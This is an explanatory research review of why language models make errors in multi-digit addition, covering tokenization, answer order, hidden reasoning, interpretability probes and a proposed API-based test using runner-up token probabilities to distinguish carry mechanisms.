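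Operand order mattered in the open models tested. On the looser of two criteria, Qwen2.5-7B got one order right and the other wrong for 7,442 of 50,000 pairs. This is evidence against a pure column method, but not against a noisy process, because changing the prompt can change the noise.

The paper also reports that many models got worse at 4 to 6 digits, better at 8 to 10, and then worse again. It interprets this as a sign that models use different tricks for different lengths. GPT-5's cycle of three digits suggests a simpler reason why accuracy can rise with length, although it wouldn't apply to models that read one digit at a time. The paper gives the figures for Qwen2.5-7B, which scores about 79% at every length from 9 to 13 digits and then declines, so its accuracy levels off where that of other models recovers.

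Suppose that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads three digits at a time, as Claude Opus 4.1 seems to, and guesses the carry at random whenever the next column has a raw sum of 9. It would get the carry wrong 5% of the time at each of the four borders between tokens in a 15-digit number, so it would get only about 81% of such sums right, far below its actual 99.81%. Unless the model worked out the sums in steps first, it must have used more than the next column most of the time. Looking only one column ahead can therefore explain at most occasional errors in strong closed models.

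### Newer models

The closed models in *AI-rithmetic* all date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released several generations of better ones. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check updated in June 2026, gives models seven multiplications, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right, and Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Mini each got 30. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10.

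Multiplying two long numbers involves adding many partial products, so a model that does it reliably should rarely fail on sums of similar length. But the longest numbers in this check have nine digits, and each perfect score comes from only seven different problems. One of those problems, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is a well-known curiosity, so its answer may appear in the training text. The newer models did much better on short numbers, but this check doesn't test whether they still make close carry errors on sums of 75 digits.

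Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, also looked for carries inside a newer open model that writes out its working, Olmo 3 7B. Dalton studied three versions of the model, saved after successive stages of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The sums had 2, 4 or 6 digits. Dalton used probes on two of the versions and could read the carries from the network's activity about equally well in both.

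Dalton then tried to change a carry, using pairs of sums that differed in the carry into one column. The experiment replaced part of the model's activity on one sum with its activity on the other. If the model used that activity as its carry, exactly one digit of the answer should change. With the better of two methods, this happened in 1 of 64 pairs for the earliest version of the model and 8 of 64 for the final one. With the other method, it never happened.

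Dalton cautions that the experiments may have targeted the wrong places, or that the network may spread the carry over many parts. Either way, a probe's success doesn't show that Olmo has a single stored carry that it could lose, and the idea of a slip in long addition requires one.

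## Could the mistakes come from tokens, output order or hidden steps?

A model can get a sum wrong without making a mistake in the addition itself. The tokenizer may have split the numbers awkwardly, or the model may have had to write the first digits of the answer before working out the last ones. It may also have done the sum in steps that the user never sees. Someone who sees only the answers can mistake the resulting errors for evidence of how the model adds.

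### Grouping digits from the right

Singh and Strouse documented the first clear case in closed models. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sums of two seven- to nine-digit numbers. They put up to eight solved examples before each problem and turned off the models' randomness.

Without commas, these models read 8302080 + 3529456 as 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6. Commas force the split that people use, with 8, 302, 080 and 3, 529, 456. On 90 problems, with eight examples each, the commas made a large difference:

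| Model | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% correct | 97.8% correct |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% correct | 98.9% correct |

Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas, so the gain doesn't come just from commas being common in ordinary text. Commas also add tokens, and each extra token gives the network another forward pass. To test whether the extra passes explained the gain, the researchers added tokens without changing the grouping, by putting commas in from the left (830,208,0) or extra spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither brought accuracy close to the level for digits grouped from the right.

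They then gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 sums, in which they controlled the lengths of the operands and the answer:

| Grouping | Length of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| From the right | Any | 98.1% |
| From the left | Same as the longer operand | 93.8% |
| From the left | Longer than both operands | 8.25% |

The last row covers 400 sums. In 365 of them, GPT-3.5 wrote three correct digits and then got the fourth wrong.

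The example above shows why the fourth digit is awkward. The operands' first tokens add up to 830 + 352 = 1182. The answer, 11831536, splits into 118, 315 and 36, so the final 2 of 1182 falls in the answer's second token, where a carry from 208 + 945 raises it to 3. The fourth digit therefore depends on the operands' first tokens, and the two digits after it depend on their second tokens. If the answer is as long as the longer operand, its tokens line up with that operand's and this doesn't happen.

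Misalignment between the two operands lowered accuracy much less. In two thirds of the sums in the middle row, the operands had different lengths, so their tokens didn't line up, and GPT-3.5 still got nearly 94% right.

### A procedure, but which one?

The regularity of this error makes it likely that GPT-3.5 follows some systematic procedure, as Singh and Strouse argue, but their own data show that the errors reveal little about it.

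OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. From these, the researchers estimated the model's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two tokens, and 2.30 when it is split evenly between ten.

| Type of sum | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Longer answer, fourth digit wrong | 2.07 |
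| Longer answer, sum correct | 2.06 |
| Wrong by one in a single digit | About 0.45 |
| Other correct sums | About 0.03 |

When the answer was longer than the operands, GPT-3.5 was right 8.25% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing one digit at random. Singh and Strouse suggest that it worked out the last two digits of the second token and guessed its first digit.

At least two mechanisms could produce this. An exact last-digit pathway would give a token ending in 15, but without a working magnitude pathway the digit in front could be anything. A network that adds column by column would make the same error if it failed to fetch the right digits from the operands' first tokens. We can therefore tell from the regular errors where the procedure breaks down, but not which procedure it is. Brown and VanLehn required a diagnosis of a child's bug to predict the digits of the wrong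 answers, which is hard to do here because the wrong digit is close to random.

Singh and Strouse also found no link between accuracy and the number of carries in a sum. This is weaker evidence against carry errors than it seems, because there were only 25 errors in 1,300 sums when digits were grouped from the right, too few to show much of a trend. Most carries also stay inside a three-digit token. In a nine-digit sum, only two of the eight places where a carry can pass between columns are between tokens.

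Of those 25 errors, 24 were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token arrives. In every case, the model's second most likely token was the correct one. These look like carry errors after all, and counting the carries in each sum was the wrong way to find them.

### Removing the effect of tokens

Commas are the obvious control for tokenization, but they can also cause errors. When Singh and Strouse put separators in unusual places, GPT-3.5 sometimes "corrected" the operands by adding zeros. Having the model read the operands in the better grouping also mattered. GPT-3.5 did nearly as well when it first rewrote the problem with commas as when the problem already had them, but it gained much less when it used commas only in its answer.

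Researchers can also choose numbers for which the grouping makes no difference. If both operands and their sum have 12 digits, for example, groups of three are the same from either end. This rules out many sums, because adding two long random numbers of the same length produces an extra digit about 60% of the time. Bie and colleagues used random numbers of this kind. GPT-5 did best at lengths that were multiples of three, but even there many answers would not have lined up with the operands.

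Singh and Strouse found that the tokenizer Anthropic used around 2023 gave only some three-digit numbers their own token. Claude Opus 4.1 seems to group digits in threes, but we can't tell from which end using the token counts that Bie and colleagues relied on, because a ten-digit number takes four tokens whether the leftover digit comes first or last.

Controlling for tokens doesn't reveal how a model adds, because models that read numbers the same way may add differently, and models that read them differently may share a mechanism. For example, the separate neurons for each digit that *Modular Arithmetic* describes exist both in models with three-digit tokens and in models with single-digit tokens.

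### Writing the answer from the front

Output order could explain the 24 off-by-one errors that remained after commas were added, because the model writes the last digit of a token before it writes the next token, which can carry into that digit.

Writing the answer from the last digit to the first removes this problem. Suppose a model adding 147 and 255 has already written the 2 and the 0 of 402. The tens digits add up to 9, but the model wrote 0, so the units must have carried a 1. The tens column therefore adds up to 10 and sends a carry to the hundreds. However long the cascade, the model can work out each carry from the previous column's two digits and the answer digit it wrote there.

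In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on sums with reversed answers, so that 128 + 367 = 495 became 128 + 367 = 594. These networks reached 100% accuracy, while networks trained on ordinary answers never did. The researchers explain that writing the last digit first gives the network a simpler function to learn.

This suggests a control for closed models, which is to ask for the last digit first. If close carry errors disappear, they probably came from having to anticipate carries. But the request brings its own difficulties:

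- Models have mostly seen answers written forwards. Lee and colleagues found that further training on reversed answers could lower the accuracy of a model that had already learned the ordinary format.
- *RevOrder* (2024) describes a model that solved an equation correctly in reversed order and then failed to turn the result around. Researchers should therefore grade the reversed digits as the model wrote them.
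- A model with three-digit tokens could write 594 in a single pass, which defeats the purpose. Spaces between the digits would force it to write them one by one.

A model might also keep making the same mistakes when it writes the answer backwards. *Shattered Compositionality* reports that small networks trained to add four numbers learned the leading digit first even when they had to write it last. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the reversed training answers with a random digit, the networks failed to learn the other three digits, even though they wrote those first. The networks that wrote forwards learned faster than those that wrote backwards, whereas Lee and colleagues found the opposite with two numbers.

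Jelassi and colleagues tested networks that produce every digit of the answer at once. After training on numbers of up to five digits, the best of these networks got only 21.3% of 20-digit sums right. Evidently, long sums can go wrong for reasons unrelated to output order.

### First digits and last digits

Output order has another effect, because each digit a model writes becomes part of the text it reads next. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) studied this in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks*. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B multiplications such as 592 × 392 = 232064. They ran each problem many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and averaged the probability that the model gave to the correct digit. These are the results for two five-digit numbers:

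| Digit | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Last | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Last, with the correct earlier digits supplied | 0.43 | 0.55 |

This seems backwards, because the last digit of 592 × 392 depends only on 2 × 2, while the first can depend on every digit of both numbers. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models round the numbers. For example, 600 × 400 = 240,000, which starts with 2, as the exact answer does. The magnitude pathway that Anthropic found does something similar for sums.

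They find it surprising that the correct earlier digits helped, because the last digit doesn't depend on them. Their explanation is that the network detects when the text so far is wrong and continues in the same way. A simpler reason may be that the correct digits helped the models track how long the answer should be, which they often failed to do. On 592 × 392, for example, the most likely sixth character from both Llama models was the end-of-text marker. Either way, a wrong last digit doesn't show that a model can't compute that digit.

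Later work suggests that the last digit is not hard in itself. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on multiplication. The digits at both ends of the answer were more than 95% correct, while accuracy in the middle fell to about 10% on the longer problems. *Shattered Compositionality* found that small networks multiplying long numbers by a single digit also learned the two ends first. The front of the answer remains fairly easy. Bolton and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by only 1.1% on average. Several newer closed models made no mistakes in *LLM Mental Math*. The weakness that Gambardella and colleagues found is probably limited to small models from 2023.

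Their method is still useful as a control. If researchers supply the correct digits up to some point and ask the model for the next one, no earlier mistake can affect its answer. Without this control, only the first wrong digit in an answer is safe to interpret.

### Working out of sight

Many closed models can write long passages of reasoning before they reply, and users may not see them. The model may have added the columns one at a time in that text and miscopied a digit, so a wrong digit in the answer doesn't have to come from a single forward pass.

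Dalton's experiments on Olmo 3 7B show that written steps can do part of the calculation. Among sums that the final version of the model finished both with and without written steps, the steps raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. Dalton then blocked the model's access to parts of its working. Hiding the step that used a carry did little more damage than hiding a random step. Hiding both that step and the one before it, where the model had usually worked out the carry, changed the digit in that column significantly more often than hiding two random steps. This also affected other digits, so the effect wasn't limited to the carry, but the model still seems to have relied on carries it had written down.

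Studies of closed models differ in whether they rule out such working:

| Study | Closed models | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and Strouse | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2023 versions | None |
| Bie and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Setting not stated |
| *A model of errors in transformers* | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | On |
| *Numeracy in Large Language Models* | Gemini 3 | Minimal and high settings compared |

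The second row matters most because Bie and colleagues have the largest collection of mistakes. Some of their results hold up anyway, because GPT-4o and the open Gemma 3 27B don't use hidden reasoning steps, and both still shifted operands and got close carries wrong. Neither kind of error therefore requires hidden steps.

Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes also don't look like random slips in written long addition, because too many of them are close carry errors. The misalignment errors of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder to interpret, because dropping a digit while copying a long number into the working would also shift every digit after it.

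Calculators and code can introduce mistakes, such as the results Gemini 2.5 Pro miscopied when using code, that aren't evidence of how the network adds. Researchers can largely avoid this by using an API and giving the model no tools. In a chat app, the company usually decides which tools the model has.

A token limit guards against hidden reasoning better than an instruction to write only the answer. Bolton and colleagues allowed their open models at most ten new tokens, enough for the longest product but not for any working. Under such a limit, a closed model that reasons first would run out of tokens and return nothing or only a fragment. APIs also generally report how many tokens a model generated, including hidden ones, so researchers can discard any reply that used many more tokens than the answer needed.

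Users may not be able to switch off reasoning in some models. Outsiders can still collect these models' mistakes, but they would reflect both the network and its written steps.

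## What test through an API would tell the mechanisms apart?

Anthropic's account of addition covers two-digit sums that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers with a single token, and the model got all 10,000 of those right. The large collections of mistakes come from other models and much longer sums. Bie and colleagues gave each model only 100 sums with two-digit operands, so a model that fails on 1% of such sums would have made about one mistake. Nearly all their other sums had answers several tokens long, and the model had to fetch the right digits again for each token.

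Mistakes on 75-digit numbers can neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's account, because Claude might combine a rough size with an exact last digit on 36 + 59 and add much longer numbers another way. A fair test needs short sums, a single forward pass, and some way to find a pattern even though the model rarely makes mistakes.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku is hard to reach

Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku on 19 February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and requests to the model now fail. Google Cloud kept it longer for existing customers, and *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists a scheduled shutdown date of 5 July 2026. Amazon Bedrock, which also offers Claude models, sets its own retirement dates, and researchers with an account there can look up the model's status in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Claude Opus 4.1, the source of the Claude mistakes that Bie and colleagues collected,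 was retired on 5 August 2026.

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers who want to compare models lose access to the ones it retires. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again. Until it does, most outsiders can run the test only on later versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic recommends as the replacement. If Haiku 4.5's mistakes didn't fit the account, the reason might be that it adds differently from its predecessor. Anyone who runs the test should save every reply, because Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before retiring a model.

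### Sums with one-token answers

A model that reads digits in groups of three can write the sum of any two two-digit numbers as one token, because these sums are at most 198. It can do the same for the 320,400 sums of two three-digit numbers that total less than 1,000.

A researcher can check, without seeing the tokenizer, whether a model writes a two-digit number as one token, because a reply of "95" should then use as many tokens as a reply of "5". Gemini models write one digit per token, so they produce the 9 and the 5 of 95 in separate passes, and this version of the test can't be used on them.

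The test has to run with reasoning off, which excludes some of the strongest models. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept a reasoning effort of "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't.

### The runner-up answer

A model gives every possible next token a probability, but the user normally sees only the token it picks. When Claude answers 95 to 36 + 59, another number is the runner-up, with the second-highest probability. Even correct answers have a runner-up, so every sum provides evidence. With a 1% error rate, 10,000 sums yield about 100 mistakes but 10,000 runners-up.

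It matters how likely the top wrong answer is compared with the right one, as well as which number it is. If a model gives 95, the right answer to one sum, a probability of 99.9% and gives 85 a probability of 0.05%, the right answer is about 2,000 times as likely as the wrong one. If that ratio is only 20 for 47 + 23, the model came much closer to failing on that sum, although it answered both correctly.

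An off-by-one runner-up, such as 94 or 96, would count against an exact last digit. An off-by-ten runner-up fits an exact last digit, but it also fits a lost carry, so its direction and its strength have to separate the two. These are the runners-up that three of the accounts predict:

| Sum | *s*, the raw sum of the units | Exact last digit, noisy size | Lost carry | Noisy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
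| 36 + 59 = 95 | 15 | 85 or 105 | 85 | No close rival |
| 31 + 64 = 95 | 5 | 85 or 105 | 105, if the model also adds false carries | No close rival |
| 47 + 23 = 70 | 10 | 60 or 80 | 60 | 60, very close |
| 46 + 23 = 69 | 9 | 59 or 79 | 79, if the model also adds false carries | 79, close |

Comparing 36 + 59 with 31 + 64, which both make 95, controls for how common each number is in text. A model may favour 85 over 105 just because 85 appears more often, but that preference should affect both sums equally. If 85 is the more likely error for 36 + 59 and 105 is for 31 + 64, the units digits must be responsible.

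That result would still not prove that the model carries. A model that gets the last digit exactly but relies too heavily on the tens digits when estimating the size would show the same pattern. The strength of the rival would distinguish this model from one with a noisy threshold. An estimate that neglects the units should be least reliable where *s* is far from 9, as in 49 + 38, while a noisy threshold should be least reliable where *s* is 9 or 10.

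If a model used the six circles found in Llama 3.1 8B and the correct sum were 95, it would be slightly more likely to answer 75 or 115 than 85 or 105.

### Who returns the probabilities

Access to runners-up has become inconsistent. OpenAI's API can return them through its "logprobs" setting, but OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting unless reasoning effort is "none", which leaves the same three models as before. In early 2026, users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.1 returned up to five. A researcher should therefore send a trial request before planning a study around a model.

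Google added logprobs to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the newer models didn't return them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer do. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them at that point, but Google Cloud guaranteed that model only until 16 October 2026.

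Anthropic's API has not traditionally offered token probabilities, but a researcher can estimate Claude's by sending the same sum many times and counting the answers. If Claude answers 79 to 46 + 23 in 12 of 1,000 tries, the probability of that wrong answer is about 1.2%. A wrong answer with a probability of one in a million would almost never appear, so this method works only on sums that are fairly hard for the model.

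### Getting the model to fail

There are several ways to raise the error rate, and each one changes something besides the difficulty.

*The Lookahead Limitation* reports a steep fall in accuracy as more numbers are added, which suggests that this is the most effective way to produce mistakes. The sum of up to ten two-digit numbers is always below 1,000, so the answer can still fit in one token. With three numbers, the sum of the ones digits, *s*, runs from 0 to 27 and the carry can be 2, so the noisy threshold predicts two peaks in errors, one near 10 and one near 20. But a network might add the first two numbers early and the third later, a step it doesn't need for 36 + 59, so results from three numbers may not apply to two.

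The researcher can use an unusual format while still asking for the sum of two numbers, for example by writing "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" or by placing the numbers in a table where the next entry has to be their sum. Tables are a good choice because Anthropic found the same 6-and-9 lookup feature active in them. Replacing digits with arbitrary symbols is too drastic a change. An unusual format can also make the model misread a number, which looks like an addition error. To check for this, the researcher can include sums such as 36 + 0 in the same format. If the model gets those wrong, it is misreading the numbers.

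Raising the temperature, a sampling setting, flattens the probabilities so that the model picks unlikely tokens more often. This doesn't change the network's calculation. It only reveals alternatives that already had some probability, so it can substitute for reading the probabilities directly. Since API version 2026-10-21, Anthropic's API returns an error for any request that sets the temperature. Earlier API versions reject non-default values only for Claude 4.7 and later models and Claude Mythos Preview, so Haiku 4.5 should still accept them there.

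### Errors plotted against *s*

The next step is to group the sums by *s* and plot the error rate, or the average strength of the runner-up, against *s*. A noisy estimate of size gives a flat line, a randomly lost carry gives a step at 10, and a noisy threshold gives a narrow peak around 9 and 10.

The plot has to show error rates rather than counts, because some values of *s* are more common than others. Among the 10,000 two-digit sums, 1,000 have an *s* of 9 and only 100 have an *s* of 18, so a model with the same error rate on every sum would still make ten times as many mistakes at 9 as at 18. Testing the same number of sums for each value is better, with three-digit operands where the two-digit ones run out. With 200 sums for each of the 19 values, the test takes 3,800 requests. If the true error rate at some value is 5%, the measured rate will typically be within about 1.5 points of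 it. If the true rate is 0.5%, there will be about one mistake per value and no visible pattern, and the researcher will need the runners-up or a harder format.

The plot could mislead if a model favours round answers, and Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that promotes "simple" numbers. Every sum with an *s* of 10 has an answer that ends in 0, so such a model would do better than it otherwise would exactly where it should do worst under the noisy threshold. Comparing 47 + 24 with 50 + 21 avoids this problem because both make 71. Since *s* is 11 in the first sum and 1 in the second, the runner-up 61 should be much stronger for 47 + 24 under the noisy threshold.

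### Two ways for a column to reach 10

Testing one-digit lookahead requires longer numbers. The useful comparison is between columns whose digits sum to 9 and reach 10 through an incoming carry, where lookahead can't determine whether the column carries, and columns whose digits sum to 10, where it always can.

Suppose that a researcher collects 40 missed carries at column sums of 10, from sums with random digits, and that 5 of them fall at a raw sum of 10. (The numbers are invented.) Under lookahead there should be none, but models make stray mistakes too, so allow 2%. Under the noisy threshold, the share should be about 25%, which is close to the 28% implied by the noise level fitted to Qwen3-4B. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one account than under the other:

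(0.25/0.02)⁵ × (0.75/0.98)³⁵ ≈ 305,000 × 0.000086 ≈ 26

So the data are about 26 times more probable under the noisy threshold, but this ratio is sensitive to small changes. One fewer mistake at a raw sum of 10 (4 instead of 5) would lower it to 1.6, and one more would raise it to about 430. The ratio also depends on the allowance for stray mistakes. If that is 5% instead of 2%, the ratio drops to 0.8, and the same 40 mistakes no longer favour the noisy threshold. The researcher therefore has to measure the stray rate, for example by counting missed carries at raw sums of 14 or more, where any would be stray mistakes under either account.

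Even with a ratio of 26, the noisy threshold may fit poorly. It predicts that about 10 out of 40 missed carries will occur at a raw sum of 10, and would produce 5 or fewer only about 4% of the time. Lookahead would produce 5 or more about 0.1% of the time. A model that mixed the two methods would fit better than either. With 50 out of 400, the same proportion as 5 out of 40, both methods alone would clearly be wrong, so a few hundred missed carries are a more sensible target than 40.

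Carefully chosen sums make the comparison cheaper. Only about one column in ten of a random sum adds up to 10, and the noisy threshold's predictions also vary with the digits further right. Both problems disappear with a pair like this, for a model that writes three digits per token:

| Sum | Hundreds column | Carry potential Φ | Lookahead | Noisy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412,478 + 325,567 = 738,045 | Raw sum 9, carry in | 1.045 | Guesses the carry | Some chance of a missed carry |
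| 412,423 + 325,622 = 738,045 | Raw sum 10, no carry in | 1.045 | Always right | The same chance |

Both problems have the same answer and the same first three digits in each operand. They also have the same carry potential, which is the sum of the operands' last three digits divided by 1,000. In both cases, a missed carry changes the first token of the answer from 738 to 737. The researcher can stop the model after that token, so that later digits don't affect the comparison, and can compare the probability of 737 as a runner-up where the API returns it.

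If the noisy threshold is right, mistakes over many such pairs should divide about equally between the two types, and the chance that ten mistakes would all be of the raw-sum-9 type is 1 in 1,024. If lookahead is right, nearly all mistakes should be of that type. The test doesn't assume a noise level, and stray mistakes affect it much less.

### Trying the test on a model with a known circuit

The test should work on an open model before anyone trusts it on a closed one. A researcher would run the same prompts on a model whose method of adding is already known, infer the mechanism using only the information an API would return, and check that inference against the known method.

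The one-layer networks that Quirke and Barez studied are a good first check on the test, because these networks are known to look two columns ahead. A test that labels one of them a noisy threshold is faulty. Llama 3.1 8B is closer to the real target. It gets 98% of two-digit sums right, which leaves about 200 mistakes to analyse, and researchers have identified 28 of the neurons that do the adding.

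The second stage is to damage the circuit and see whether the mistakes change as they should. Scoring the candidate answers on the remaining circles, with equal weights, gives these predictions for Llama:

| Neurons switched off | Mistake that should become most common |
|---|---|
| Period 2 | Off by 1 |
| Periods 5 and 10 | Off by 2 |
| Period 20 | Off by 10 |
| Periods 20, 50 and 100 | Any multiple of 10 |

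Feucht and colleagues have already seen some of the first effect. The other predictions are untested, and they may fail simply because neurons nobody has identified compensate for the damage.

It would help if two people did this work. One would switch off a group of neurons, or nothing, and the other would see only the answers and say what, if anything, had changed. Someone who knew what had been switched off could too easily find the expected pattern in a few dozen mistakes.

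Researchers have already used both halves of this approach on other tasks. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested Anthropic's method on GPT-2 Small, a small OpenAI model. Earlier researchers had worked out how this model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Circuit tracing found relevant features, including some that promote large numbers. But the neurons identified in the earlier work adjust to the starting year, while the most influential feature hardly did, and would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Goodfire built its graph from a single prompt, which may explain part of the difference. A method can evidently find real parts of a circuit and still describe it differently from an earlier, careful study, so a test based on addition errors should at least be tried on a model whose mechanism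 is already known.

The part of the test that damages the model comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The paper sorted 23 neurons into six groups, labeled each group with a guess at its function, and turned each group up or down. For five of the six, the answer changed as the label implied. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name other states' capitals. The "state" group had no such effect, although its label had seemed as reasonable as the others, so the intervention was needed to show which label to doubt.

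### Different circuits, same mistakes

A test that passed all these checks still couldn't tell some mechanisms apart. A noisy size estimate and a weak largest circle lead to the same off-by-ten mistakes, and they may be two descriptions of one circuit. A half-learned carry can also look like a noisy one. Calibration would show how often the test misclassifies such cases, but testing more sums wouldn't separate them.

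Ameisen and colleagues could check their copy of Claude by making the same changes to it and the original. Outsiders can affect a closed model only by changing the prompt. Anthropic still has the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it could run the sums and switch off the features in the same model.
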